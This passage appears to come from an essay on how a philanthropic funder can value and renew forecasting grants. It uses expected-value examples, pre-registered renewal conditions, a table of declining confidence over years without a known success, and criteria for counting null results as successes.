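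A forecast can do harm by influencing decisions. Suppose one guides how $10 million is spent, and the money does 4% more good if the forecast is right and 4% less if it is wrong. With a 75% chance of being right, the forecast is worth $200,000. At 60% it is worth $80,000, and at 50% it is worth nothing, however many people follow it.

A prominent mistake can also damage trust in later warnings. Abramovitch expects *AI 2027* to make people who worry about AI look as if they had cried wolf. One of its defenders in the LessWrong discussion shared this concern but was unsure how large the effect would be, and thought many readers would still give the scenario some credit if its main events happened a few years late. Grants for platforms carry another risk because successful prediction markets may encourage gambling. The institute's chief executive agrees that much of the markets' impact seems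 negative, and regards the institute's expert panels as separate from them.

### Renewal conditions written before the grant

Critics asked the institute when, if ever, supporters of forecasting would agree to give up. A funder can answer that question before it makes the first payment. For a panel that forecasts whether progress will be fast, the foundation might agree to these terms:

1. The foundation names the decision, the person who will make it and the date, and writes down the probability at which it would change plans (40%).
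2. It records what it would do without the forecast.
3. The panel delivers its forecast and reasoning early enough for the foundation to act on them.
4. An outside reviewer later asks the decision-maker what the forecast changed, and estimates the benefit in dollars.
5. Both sides agree how many unsuccessful years will end the funding.

Suppose the panel costs $300,000 a year. If it works, it has a 30% chance each year of improving a decision by $2 million, so it is worth $600,000 a year on average. If it does not work, it is worth nothing. The foundation should then keep paying as long as it thinks the panel is at least 50% likely to work. Say it starts at 70%:

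| Years without a known success | If the foundation learns of every success | If it learns of half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 66% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% |
| 3 | 44% | 59% |
| 4 | 36% | 55% |
| 5 | 28% | 51% |
| 6 | 22% | 47% |

The foundation should stop after three years if it would know about every success, but after six if half of them stay hidden. Secrecy could therefore cost it an extra $900,000 on a panel that does not work, which is a good reason to pay for the outside reviewer. The rule is a little too strict, because one success would show that the panel works and is worth funding for longer. It would also end some good panels by mistake, since a panel that works has a 34% chance of going three years without a success.

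Coefficient Giving now makes its forecasting grants through funds with broader aims. One commenter expects this to make the grants more useful, because staff will presumably compare them with other ways to reach the same goal. Abramovitch has no preference as long as the grants continue. The change makes it easier to stop funding one kind of forecasting without abandoning the rest. For example, a funder persuaded by Abramovitch's argument could stop subsidising platforms and still pay for a forecast that a particular official has requested.

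### When a null result is a success

A funder that renews grants only when they change a decision will stop funding some good studies. The 70% study in the two-plan example is worth $420,000 to the foundation, but 58% of the time it comes out "slow" and the foundation keeps its plan. Three such studies on separate decisions would all come out "slow" about one time in five.

The foundation should count a "slow" result as a success if the study was accurate enough that a "fast" result would have changed the foundation's plan. It can judge this from the study's design before anyone knows the result. The 60% study is not accurate enough. A "slow" result from a more accurate study also saves money, because the foundation can skip a second study.

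Measurements need a similar condition, because a finding of no effect may only mean that the study was too imprecise to detect one. Suppose the foundation would change its plans only if AI made researchers at least 1.5 times as fast. If the method had no serious bias, an estimate of 1.1 times with an interval from 0.9 to 1.3 would be enough to decide, but the same estimate with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0 would not. The foundation can write a maximum interval width into the grant agreement and pay the researchers in full if they meet it, whatever speedup they find.
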